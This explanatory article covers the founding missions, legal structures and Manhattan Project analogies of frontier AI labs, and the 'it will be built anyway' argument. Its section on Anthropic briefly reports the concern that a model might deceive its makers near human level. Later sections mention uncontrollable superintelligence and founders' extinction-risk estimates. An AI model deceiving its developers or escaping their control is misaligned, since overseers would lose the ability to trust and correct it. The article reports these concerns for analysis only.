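# Founding missions and historical analogies in frontier AI laboratories

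## What are the frontier AI labs, and what was the Manhattan Project?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. Training uses vast amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most organisations can afford. DeepMind, the oldest of the well-known labs, started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and a group of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. All three began with a stated purpose beyond making money, and their leaders have often explained their work by comparing it with great projects of the past. The most common comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret United States government programme that built the first atomic bombs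 during the Second World War.

### The companies at the frontier

No authority keeps a list of frontier labs, and in everyday use the word "frontier" is relative. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* defines frontier models as the most advanced systems currently available. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses fixed thresholds instead. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because these thresholds measure computation and revenue rather than capability, the act could cover the developer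 of a mediocre model but not the developer of a stronger model trained more efficiently.

Few dispute which American companies are frontier labs. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) lists three companies that began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI) and a group of technology giants that came to AI later, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies competing for the lead.

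China has many more developers, with more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a competitive model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and the retail and cloud company Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are also among the strongest developers. Most of these firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, while the leading American labs mostly keep their weights private.

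The Chinese companies are at the frontier in some months and just behind it in others. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third that month on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, a revised version of the same index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months, and linked it to tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and to better defences against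 distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Chinese labs are also small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

A reasonable list for December 2026 therefore has Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, Meta and xAI behind them, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the nearest Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel graded nine companies on safety in July, used a similar list but included France's Mistral instead of Moonshot. Meta and Alibaba were large businesses long before they trained large models, so the question of a founding mission arises mainly for the companies that began as AI ventures.

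### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Definitions of both terms vary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines AGI as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and superintelligence as anything that surpasses them, which is a lower bar for superintelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

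A model might match people on every test of reasoning but still fail at jobs that take months of dealing with colleagues and customers. It would then have human-level abilities by one of these definitions but fall short of OpenAI's. There is no agreed test for either term. When a company ties a promise to the arrival of AGI, the promise's effect depends largely on who decides that AGI has arrived.

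### What makes a mission binding

Courts usually do not enforce a purpose stated on a website or in a founder's letter. To bind anyone, the purpose must be in the company's legal documents, and its force then depends on the kind of company. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most for them.

A nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits to owners. It can sell things and pay good salaries, but it must use its assets for the purpose written in its certificate of incorporation. The state attorney general can sue it on the public's behalf. Its directors can also sue, as can some donors whose gifts carried written conditions. The tax authorities can withdraw its exemption if insiders enrich themselves. Ordinary citizens generally cannot sue, even if the stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity.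 In practice, outside enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general, who may sue, negotiate a settlement or do nothing.

OpenAI introduced the term "capped-profit" in 2019 for a commercial arm controlled by its nonprofit. The term is not a category in corporate law. Investors agree by contract to a ceiling on their returns, and anything above it goes to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who puts in $10 million can take out at most $1 billion. A cap that high has no effect unless the company becomes one of the most profitable in history. The people who signed the contract can enforce the cap, but they can also agree to change it. An outsider who objects has to turn to the attorney general, who has power over the nonprofit.

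A public benefit corporation is an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, with shareholders and no limit on what they can earn. Its charter names a public benefit, and Delaware law requires the directors to balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over that balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). Courts will generally uphold a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The company must report on its public benefit to shareholders every two years, but Delaware does not require it to publish the report. Directors therefore have firm legal cover for putting the mission ahead of profit in a particular case, but outsiders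 have almost no means of making them do so.

Companies can add private arrangements to any of these forms, such as a special class of shares that lets an independent trust choose directors. How effective such an arrangement is depends on its wording and on who can amend it.

### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Physicists soon realised that each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one.

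Three years of committees and university research followed. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over, and on 17 September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge. Roosevelt approved full-scale production that December. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) describes how Groves went straight from unfinished research to giant factories, skipping the pilot plants that industry would normally have built first. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The project employed hundreds of thousands of people, very few of whom knew its purpose, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*.

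The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, and Gosling gives about $2.2 billion. On the Brookings figures, Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for roughly five-sixths of the spending and Los Alamos for 4 per cent. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, uses these numbers to suggest that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress much the same in 1945, saying that the bomb could not have been built without scientists or by scientists alone.

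The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May. Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, though the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944. Szilard, who had helped begin the effort, circulated a petition among project scientists before the bombs fell, but it never reached President Truman, as Nautilus recounts. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and more than 200,000 people had died by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

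### How a historical analogy works

An analogy applies something known about one case to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form: if a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, then T plausibly has Q too, or something like it. In a historical analogy, the source is a past event. The conclusion is never certain, and even many resemblances may give it little support if none of them is relevant to Q.

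In the nineteenth century, some physicists used an analogy with sound to study the light given off by hot gases. The analogy was helpful as a description, since each element emits light at its own set of sharp frequencies, much as an instrument has its own notes. But these physicists also inferred that an atom's frequencies would follow the pattern of musical overtones, which on an ideal string are whole-number multiples of one basic frequency (f, 2f, 3f), and this prediction failed. The frequencies of hydrogen's visible lines are proportional to 1/4 − 1/n², where n is 3, 4, 5 and so on, so they crowd together towards a limit, while overtones stay evenly spaced. Quantum theory later explained the hydrogen pattern without reference to sound.

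People use historical analogies to describe, to predict, to recommend a policy and to justify a choice, among other things. Each of these uses has its own standard. A description needs only a real resemblance. A prediction needs the cause that produced the past outcome to be at work in the present case too. For a recommendation, the policy must have succeeded in the past case for reasons that still hold, and people must want the same result now. A justification relies on approval of a precedent, so it fails if the precedent was wrong or if the fact that excused it is missing today.

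Someone who compares an AI company to the Manhattan Project may mean only that it gathers gifted people around an expensive and dangerous goal. Or they may be predicting that rivals will catch up within a few years, urging the government to take control, or arguing that it is right to build something dangerous because someone worse would otherwise build it first. That last argument requires a real rival who is close to succeeding. Szilard and Einstein had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, but the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared.

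People do not always choose their precedents with such questions in mind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. Seventy per cent used the film when it resembled the case on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying structure matched. In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May traced policy disasters in part to haphazard uses of history, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

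Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI and found that several of the ways they use the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software, understanding why would help anyone drafting rules for AI.

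## What did the founders say their labs were for?

DeepMind's founders had no leading rival to respond to when they started the company in 2010, but most later founders did, and several had just left that rival. In their founding statements, these later founders described research plans and also argued about whom the world can trust with powerful AI. They argued this more bluntly in private emails.

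### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a chess master who had designed games and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind with the computer scientist Shane Legg and with Mustafa Suleyman, whom DeepMind (2019) calls a serial entrepreneur. For years Hassabis has described the mission in much the same words, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Some fifteen years after the founding, he recalled in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that the founders wanted to be the first company to build AGI and meant to apply it mainly to scientific problems. He was already describing the mission in those words not long after Google bought DeepMind, when he also called the company a kind of Apollo Programme for AI, as International Business Times reported.

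The first half of the mission means building programs that learn many different tasks from data, unlike older AI programs, which followed rules written for a single task. The second half means using them to solve problems that people have failed to solve. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) trace the motive to Hassabis's childhood questions about time, gravity and consciousness, on which he thinks science has made surprisingly little progress in fifty years. His standard for AGI fits that motive. He suggests that a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 should be able to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

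The formula includes nothing about danger or rivals, although Legg worried about both. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also feared an arms race if large companies or governments began to panic in secret. He doubted that anyone could work out in theory how to make such an AI safe before knowing how it would work. Before DeepMind existed, he had written that relying entirely on one centrally coordinated project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several teams, drop those that stalled, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress.

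DeepMind's first money came through people who shared Legg's worry. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in superhuman AI. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that such AI could kill everyone, who introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. According to another *Book review* of the biography, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was unfashionable, and had stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

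Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014 for about $500 million, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. He told Fortune that he knew he was underselling, but he cared about the mission and thought Google's computing power would speed it up. He was probably sincere, and he was right about the computing power. The sale also gave one of the largest companies in the world control of the leading AGI project, which led to the founding of OpenAI.

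### OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, did not take AI safety seriously. By Musk's account, the two were close friends and argued about it late at night. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), had separately reached a similar view of Google. On 25 May 2015 he wrote Musk an email that became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

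Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and if the project worked, its staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The project would comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

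Altman did not explain his comparison to the Manhattan Project, but he seems to have meant a small group of the best people, assembled quickly because someone else might succeed first. He did not adopt the project's state ownership or secrecy.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court file. The lab would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", by which Altman meant a future where power was spread widely, which he thought was the safest kind. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, California.

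Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding what that required when it was not obvious. He suggested himself and Musk as two of the five. The court copy redacts the other three names, but a fuller version lists Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive a salary and YC shares, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Whoever ran the team should probably not sit on the governing board. Altman left open which work to publish, and asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to support the project publicly, because that would help recruitment.

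Altman's last point was about a letter calling for regulation of AI. He suggested waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

The plan's stated aim was to spread power among individuals. But a lab that creates the first general AI will be the only one that has it, at least for a while, and under the plan five people would settle the difficult questions about its use. Altman apparently relied on the character of those five to reconcile this arrangement with the aim.

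In November, Altman described a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted it to be independent of YC and thought an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He also insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding instead of the draft's $100 million, so as not to sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. In December he reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. The mission was also part of the offer to recruits. On launch day, with DeepMind reportedly preparing large counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits were in good spirits and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

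OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit research company. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need to make money for investors. It would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk and Altman co-chaired it, with Ilya Sutskever, recruited from Google, as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

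OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither Google nor the Manhattan Project. OpenAI had also dropped the ambition to build the first general AI. It hoped instead that, when human-level AI came within reach, there would be a leading institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interests. OpenAI did not state what it would do if another lab got there first until it published its charter in 2018.

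In its 2015 launch statement, OpenAI hoped that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. The copy on that website in 2026 says "as possible" and leaves out "safely". The original wording is more cautious and closer to what the founders privately thought. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

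### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, and at least nine other colleagues joined him at the new company, Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The following May, Anthropic (2021) described itself as an AI safety and research company that would make the fundamental advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million. Other investors included former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted for his board of five.

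The announcement did not explain the break with OpenAI, and later explanations have changed in emphasis. OpenAI had said in December 2020 that the departing group would probably focus less on products and more on research. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) tied the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving almost without end with more computation, and that scale alone would not give models good values, so safety needed work of its own.

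In early 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the first belief but had not taken seriously enough the duty to build the technology well. Later that year, The Decoder reported him as saying that he had lost trust in their sincerity. In June 2026, he said in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026) that disagreements over safety were real but would not have been enough to make him leave. He said he left because he had seen dishonesty and could not trust the people in charge.

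These accounts can all be true, but most come from one side, and the harshest came when the two companies were competing for the same customers. The earlier versions are better evidence of what the founders believed in 2021.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest case for the company's existence. It argues that AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. It also argues that much of the necessary safety research is possible only on the largest models, so a safety lab has to build, or at least have, frontier models. Some dangers, such as a system capable of deceiving its makers, may appear only near human level, and some safety methods do not work at all on small models. Researchers also have to see how behaviour changes as models get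 larger. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that safety-minded research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It describes its approach as a portfolio across three scenarios. If safety proves easy, the company matters less. If it proves hard but solvable, the company's job is to find methods and spread them. If it proves essentially unsolvable, the job is to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they can stop the development of dangerous AI.

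Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for thinking and learning, found this unpersuasive. In *Anthropic*, he objects that the document never discusses incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to go faster, and that a promise to resist those reasons needs a long defence. He also asks why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

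Anthropic's answer to that last question is the "race to the top", which *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei explains how it is meant to work. Anthropic first adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack. His example is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, which the company funded for years without any commercial return. Some researchers choose Anthropic because of this work, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Rivals then start their own teams, some because they admire the work and others because they do not want to look irresponsible. Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find another practice to lead on. Amodei says the approach is "not about being the good guy" but about arranging things so that every company can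 be.

For this to work, outsiders have to see the practice and care about it. A published interpretability paper meets that condition, but holding back a model that nobody knows about or spending an extra month on tests does not, so the mechanism should be weakest for the precautions that take the most time. Amodei described a tougher version to Bloomberg Originals that does depend on some companies being the good guys. In that version, the trustworthy companies band together until the others have little choice but to adopt the same standards.

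### The later labs

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. The company announced that July that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. In April, Musk had told an interviewer that OpenAI was training its models to lie for political reasons, and that he wanted to offer a third option beside OpenAI and Google. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, since people are an interesting part of it. This offers little assurance, because people dissect or cage many animals they find interesting. In March, Musk had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and he registered xAI in Nevada the same month. He said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

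Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a short statement, they promised that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety always remained ahead, but did not say how they would know that it was. They also said that their business model would shield work on both safety and capabilities from short-term commercial pressure.

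Meta was already a very large company when it set up its superintelligence lab in 2025. In a letter that July, Zuckerberg promised everyone "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that helps each user pursue their own goals. He said other companies wanted to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. His promise is close to the hope for "individual empowerment" in Altman's email of June 2015, but Zuckerberg used it to criticise Altman's company, among others.

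Mistral's three founders left DeepMind and Meta to start the company in Paris in 2023. They promised to bring open models to the frontier, both to offer a credible alternative to what they called an emerging AI oligopoly and to guard against censorship and bias. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, has compared talk of AGI to talk of creating God, and says he does not believe in either God or AGI.

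DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, aims to build AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese interviewers that curiosity was the main motive. He also said that China could not remain a follower forever, and that the real gap with the United States was the difference between originality and imitation. He intended to close that gap by doing original research and publishing it openly.

| Lab | Year | Stated purpose | Danger or rival | Proposed remedy | Legal form at founding | First funders |
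|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | None named | General learning systems, applied to science | Private British company | Peter Thiel and others |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole | In public, self-interested developers; in private, Google | Research free of the profit motive, widely shared | Delaware nonprofit | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, YC Research |
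| Anthropic | 2021 | Build capable, reliable AI and deploy it for people's benefit | Unsafe AI; OpenAI's leadership | Safety research on frontier models | Delaware public benefit corporation | Tallinn, James McClave, Moskovitz, Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| xAI | 2023 | Understand the true nature of the universe | OpenAI and Google; models trained to be "politically correct" | A truth-seeking AI | Nevada public benefit corporation | Musk, then private investors |
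| Mistral | 2023 | Bring open models to the frontier | An AI oligopoly | Models anyone can download | Private French company | Lightspeed, Schmidt, Xavier Niel and others |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Explore AGI out of curiosity | China's position as a follower | Original research, published openly | Private Chinese company | The hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | Commercial pressure | No earlier products | Private American company | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
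| Meta's superintelligence lab | 2025 | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Centrally directed superintelligence | Assistants under each user's control | Division of a listed company | Meta |

### "It will be built anyway"

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all justify their existence with versions of one argument. Altman's email of May 2015 fits the whole of it into a few lines:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not we build it.
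2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We would do better than the present leader.
4. So we should build it.

Anthropic's second premise is milder. It calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. That requires Anthropic to be among the leaders, though not first.

The argument that powerful AI is "coming anyway" holds only if the date and the number of competitors would stay roughly the same whether or not this particular lab joined in. Few people in the field doubt that somebody will build it eventually, but that alone isn't enough. Amodei gave Fridman some evidence against the argument when he said that a single-digit number of people had driven the whole field forward by realising that larger models would keep getting better. Several of them founded Anthropic,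 which says that the same team led the work on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed in 2020 how far scaling could go. If so few people mattered so much, the pace of AI depended partly on who was working on it. In the same conversation, Amodei also gave the best reply, which is that the discovery was easy and anyone could have plotted the same graphs if someone had told them it was important. On that view, the field would have got there without the founders, who brought the date forward by perhaps a few years.

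Governments could also stop, or at least slow, AI development by law. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the pressure they now cite. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that they have stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Altman planned to hold back the letter on regulation until his lab was running, a small early example of building first and asking for rules later. Amodei answers that a global pause is not possible, much as nuclear rivals could not simply agree to stop. Anthropic writes that it might prefer progress to take centuries rather than decades, but that it has to prepare for what it expects, not what it hopes for.

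That answer is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2015. Several countries now have capable developers, so one company's withdrawal would change little. In 2015 the field was not crowded, so Altman could not rely on that reason, and he was proposing to add another developer.

The second premise depends on how long a lead lasts. If the first powerful system can quickly improve itself, its owner might gain an advantage that nobody could overturn. OpenAI's founders feared this, and Musk complained in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. If rivals catch up within months, as Chinese developers have been doing with openly released models, being first matters much less, and the most careless developer's conduct may matter more than the leader's. Brockman described something closer to this second case when he told a journalist's fact-checker in March 2016 that many AI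 agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI's founders thus held two safety theories at once, that they should reach AGI before Google and that they should make sure no one was far ahead.

The premise fails altogether if nobody can control the system, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be about as dangerous whether a careful lab or a careless one built it. Anthropic accepts this and says that in its most pessimistic scenario nobody should develop very advanced AI. It argues, however, that a careful lab at the frontier is more likely to find out which scenario is real, and to say so. That is a good reason to have such a lab, provided it would publish evidence that could end its own business.

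The third premise is the one founders are worst placed to judge. OpenAI's founders thought they would do better than Google, and within six years some of their senior colleagues thought they could do better than OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever later thought so too. They cannot all have been right about one another. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever applied the founding argument to Musk himself, writing to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

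Even honest founders would wrongly start labs more often than they expect. Suppose that five well-meaning groups are each considering starting a lab, that another lab would make matters worse, and that each group has a one in five chance of wrongly believing that it would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This chance rises with the number of groups that could act alone, because the most optimistic group can go ahead even if all the others decide not to. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

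Founders answer with evidence that they are different. In 2015, OpenAI pointed to its structure, which left it with no shareholders to satisfy. Amodei points to Anthropic's conduct. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had real commercial costs, which make it better evidence than a statement of values. But Anthropic made that choice in its second year, when it had few customers and much less to lose than it has now.

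Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if building a rival lab is better than the alternatives, such as joining the leader and improving it from within, working for regulation, or doing safety research on other labs' models. The benefits must also outweigh the extra competition a new lab brings. Anthropic's reply is that having its own lab gives it access to frontier models. *The Checklist*, an essay by one of its researchers, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on having frontier technology, and that staying close to the frontier is perhaps its top priority for now, within safety limits that could be very demanding. This argument was more convincing in 2021, when outsiders could rarely examine a large model, than it is now that anyone can download strong ones. But outsiders still cannot study the most capable models before their release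 or decide how their makers train them.

Founders can also misjudge how close the rival is. In the same month as his complaint about DeepMind, Musk told his colleagues that its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019. Musk added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Although that may be sound advice in ordinary business, it biases a founder towards entering a dangerous race.

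Safe Superintelligence relies on part of the argument. Its founders say that superintelligence is within reach and that their company's structure suits the task better than that of a company with products to sell, but their launch statement does not claim that someone worse will otherwise get there first. DeepMind's founders could not have used the argument in 2010, because there was no leader to displace. They wanted to be first, and justified it by what AGI would do for science. Zuckerberg's letter and Mistral's statements are about who gets to use AI, and would make sense even if every other lab were perfectly careful. Liang wanted a Chinese company to do original work at the frontier, and would presumably have wanted it just as much however trustworthy the Americans leading the field were.

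## Which historical comparisons do the labs make, and what for?

Lab leaders have compared their work, or the institutions they want around it, to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the physics laboratory CERN, nuclear inspectors, the New Deal and electricity. They usually make these comparisons to get something from the listener, such as money, a new law or patience with enormous spending, and they tend to choose the comparison that suits that aim.

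Most of what outsiders know about lab leaders' interest in Oppenheimer and Los Alamos comes from interviews, emails released in court and a biographer's recollections. In their own published writing, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic discuss nuclear inspection, arms sales and steam engines more.

### One team or many

Hassabis hoped that the world's best AI researchers would work together on the last stage of AGI in a secluded research centre, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography, as quoted in *Book review*. He took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and partly from the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where gifted children train to fight aliens. He thought the best chance of safe AI lay in a "singleton", meaning a single project with no serious competitor. Without a rival to hurry it, the team could take its time over the dangerous steps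 and keep its results to itself. Of all the labs' comparisons, this is the clearest argument for concentrating AI development in one secret project, though it comes from the biography and not from anything DeepMind published.

The plan depended on other ambitious people agreeing to join. Hassabis felt that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had double-crossed him by attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then backing a second team, OpenAI.

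Mallaby gave a livelier version at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* in April 2026. He had planned to be tactful about raising the atomic bomb with AI founders, but they raised it themselves. When he asked about DeepMind's first London office, Hassabis told him that Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis said it was perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project". Mallaby was entertaining an audience from memory, so the quotation may not be exact. But he had interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and the story fits the plan in the book.

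In public, Hassabis had preferred to use Apollo as a comparison, as he did soon after DeepMind's sale to Google. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo brought talented people together for one enormous goal, but it did not lead to the bombing of Hiroshima, which makes it a better comparison for recruiting.

More recently he has talked about CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together and whose scientists publish their results. In January 2026 he said he would like the final steps towards AGI to happen in a similar international institution, with philosophers, economists and social scientists working alongside the engineers. This keeps the single team of his original plan but gives up the secrecy, and DeepMind would be one member of the team rather than all of it. Nobody had agreed to form such a team, and he admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky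 at the moment". He also said that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in April, he described DeepMind as only one actor among five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs.

Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015, but has since moved further from the idea of a single team. In a blog post on 10 April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he borrowed the "ring of power" from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, where a magic ring corrupts whoever owns it. In the longer quotation in PC Gamer (2026), he compares the ring to "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI,'" not to AGI itself. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports him less precisely, as saying that AGI itself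 has this quality. Altman proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

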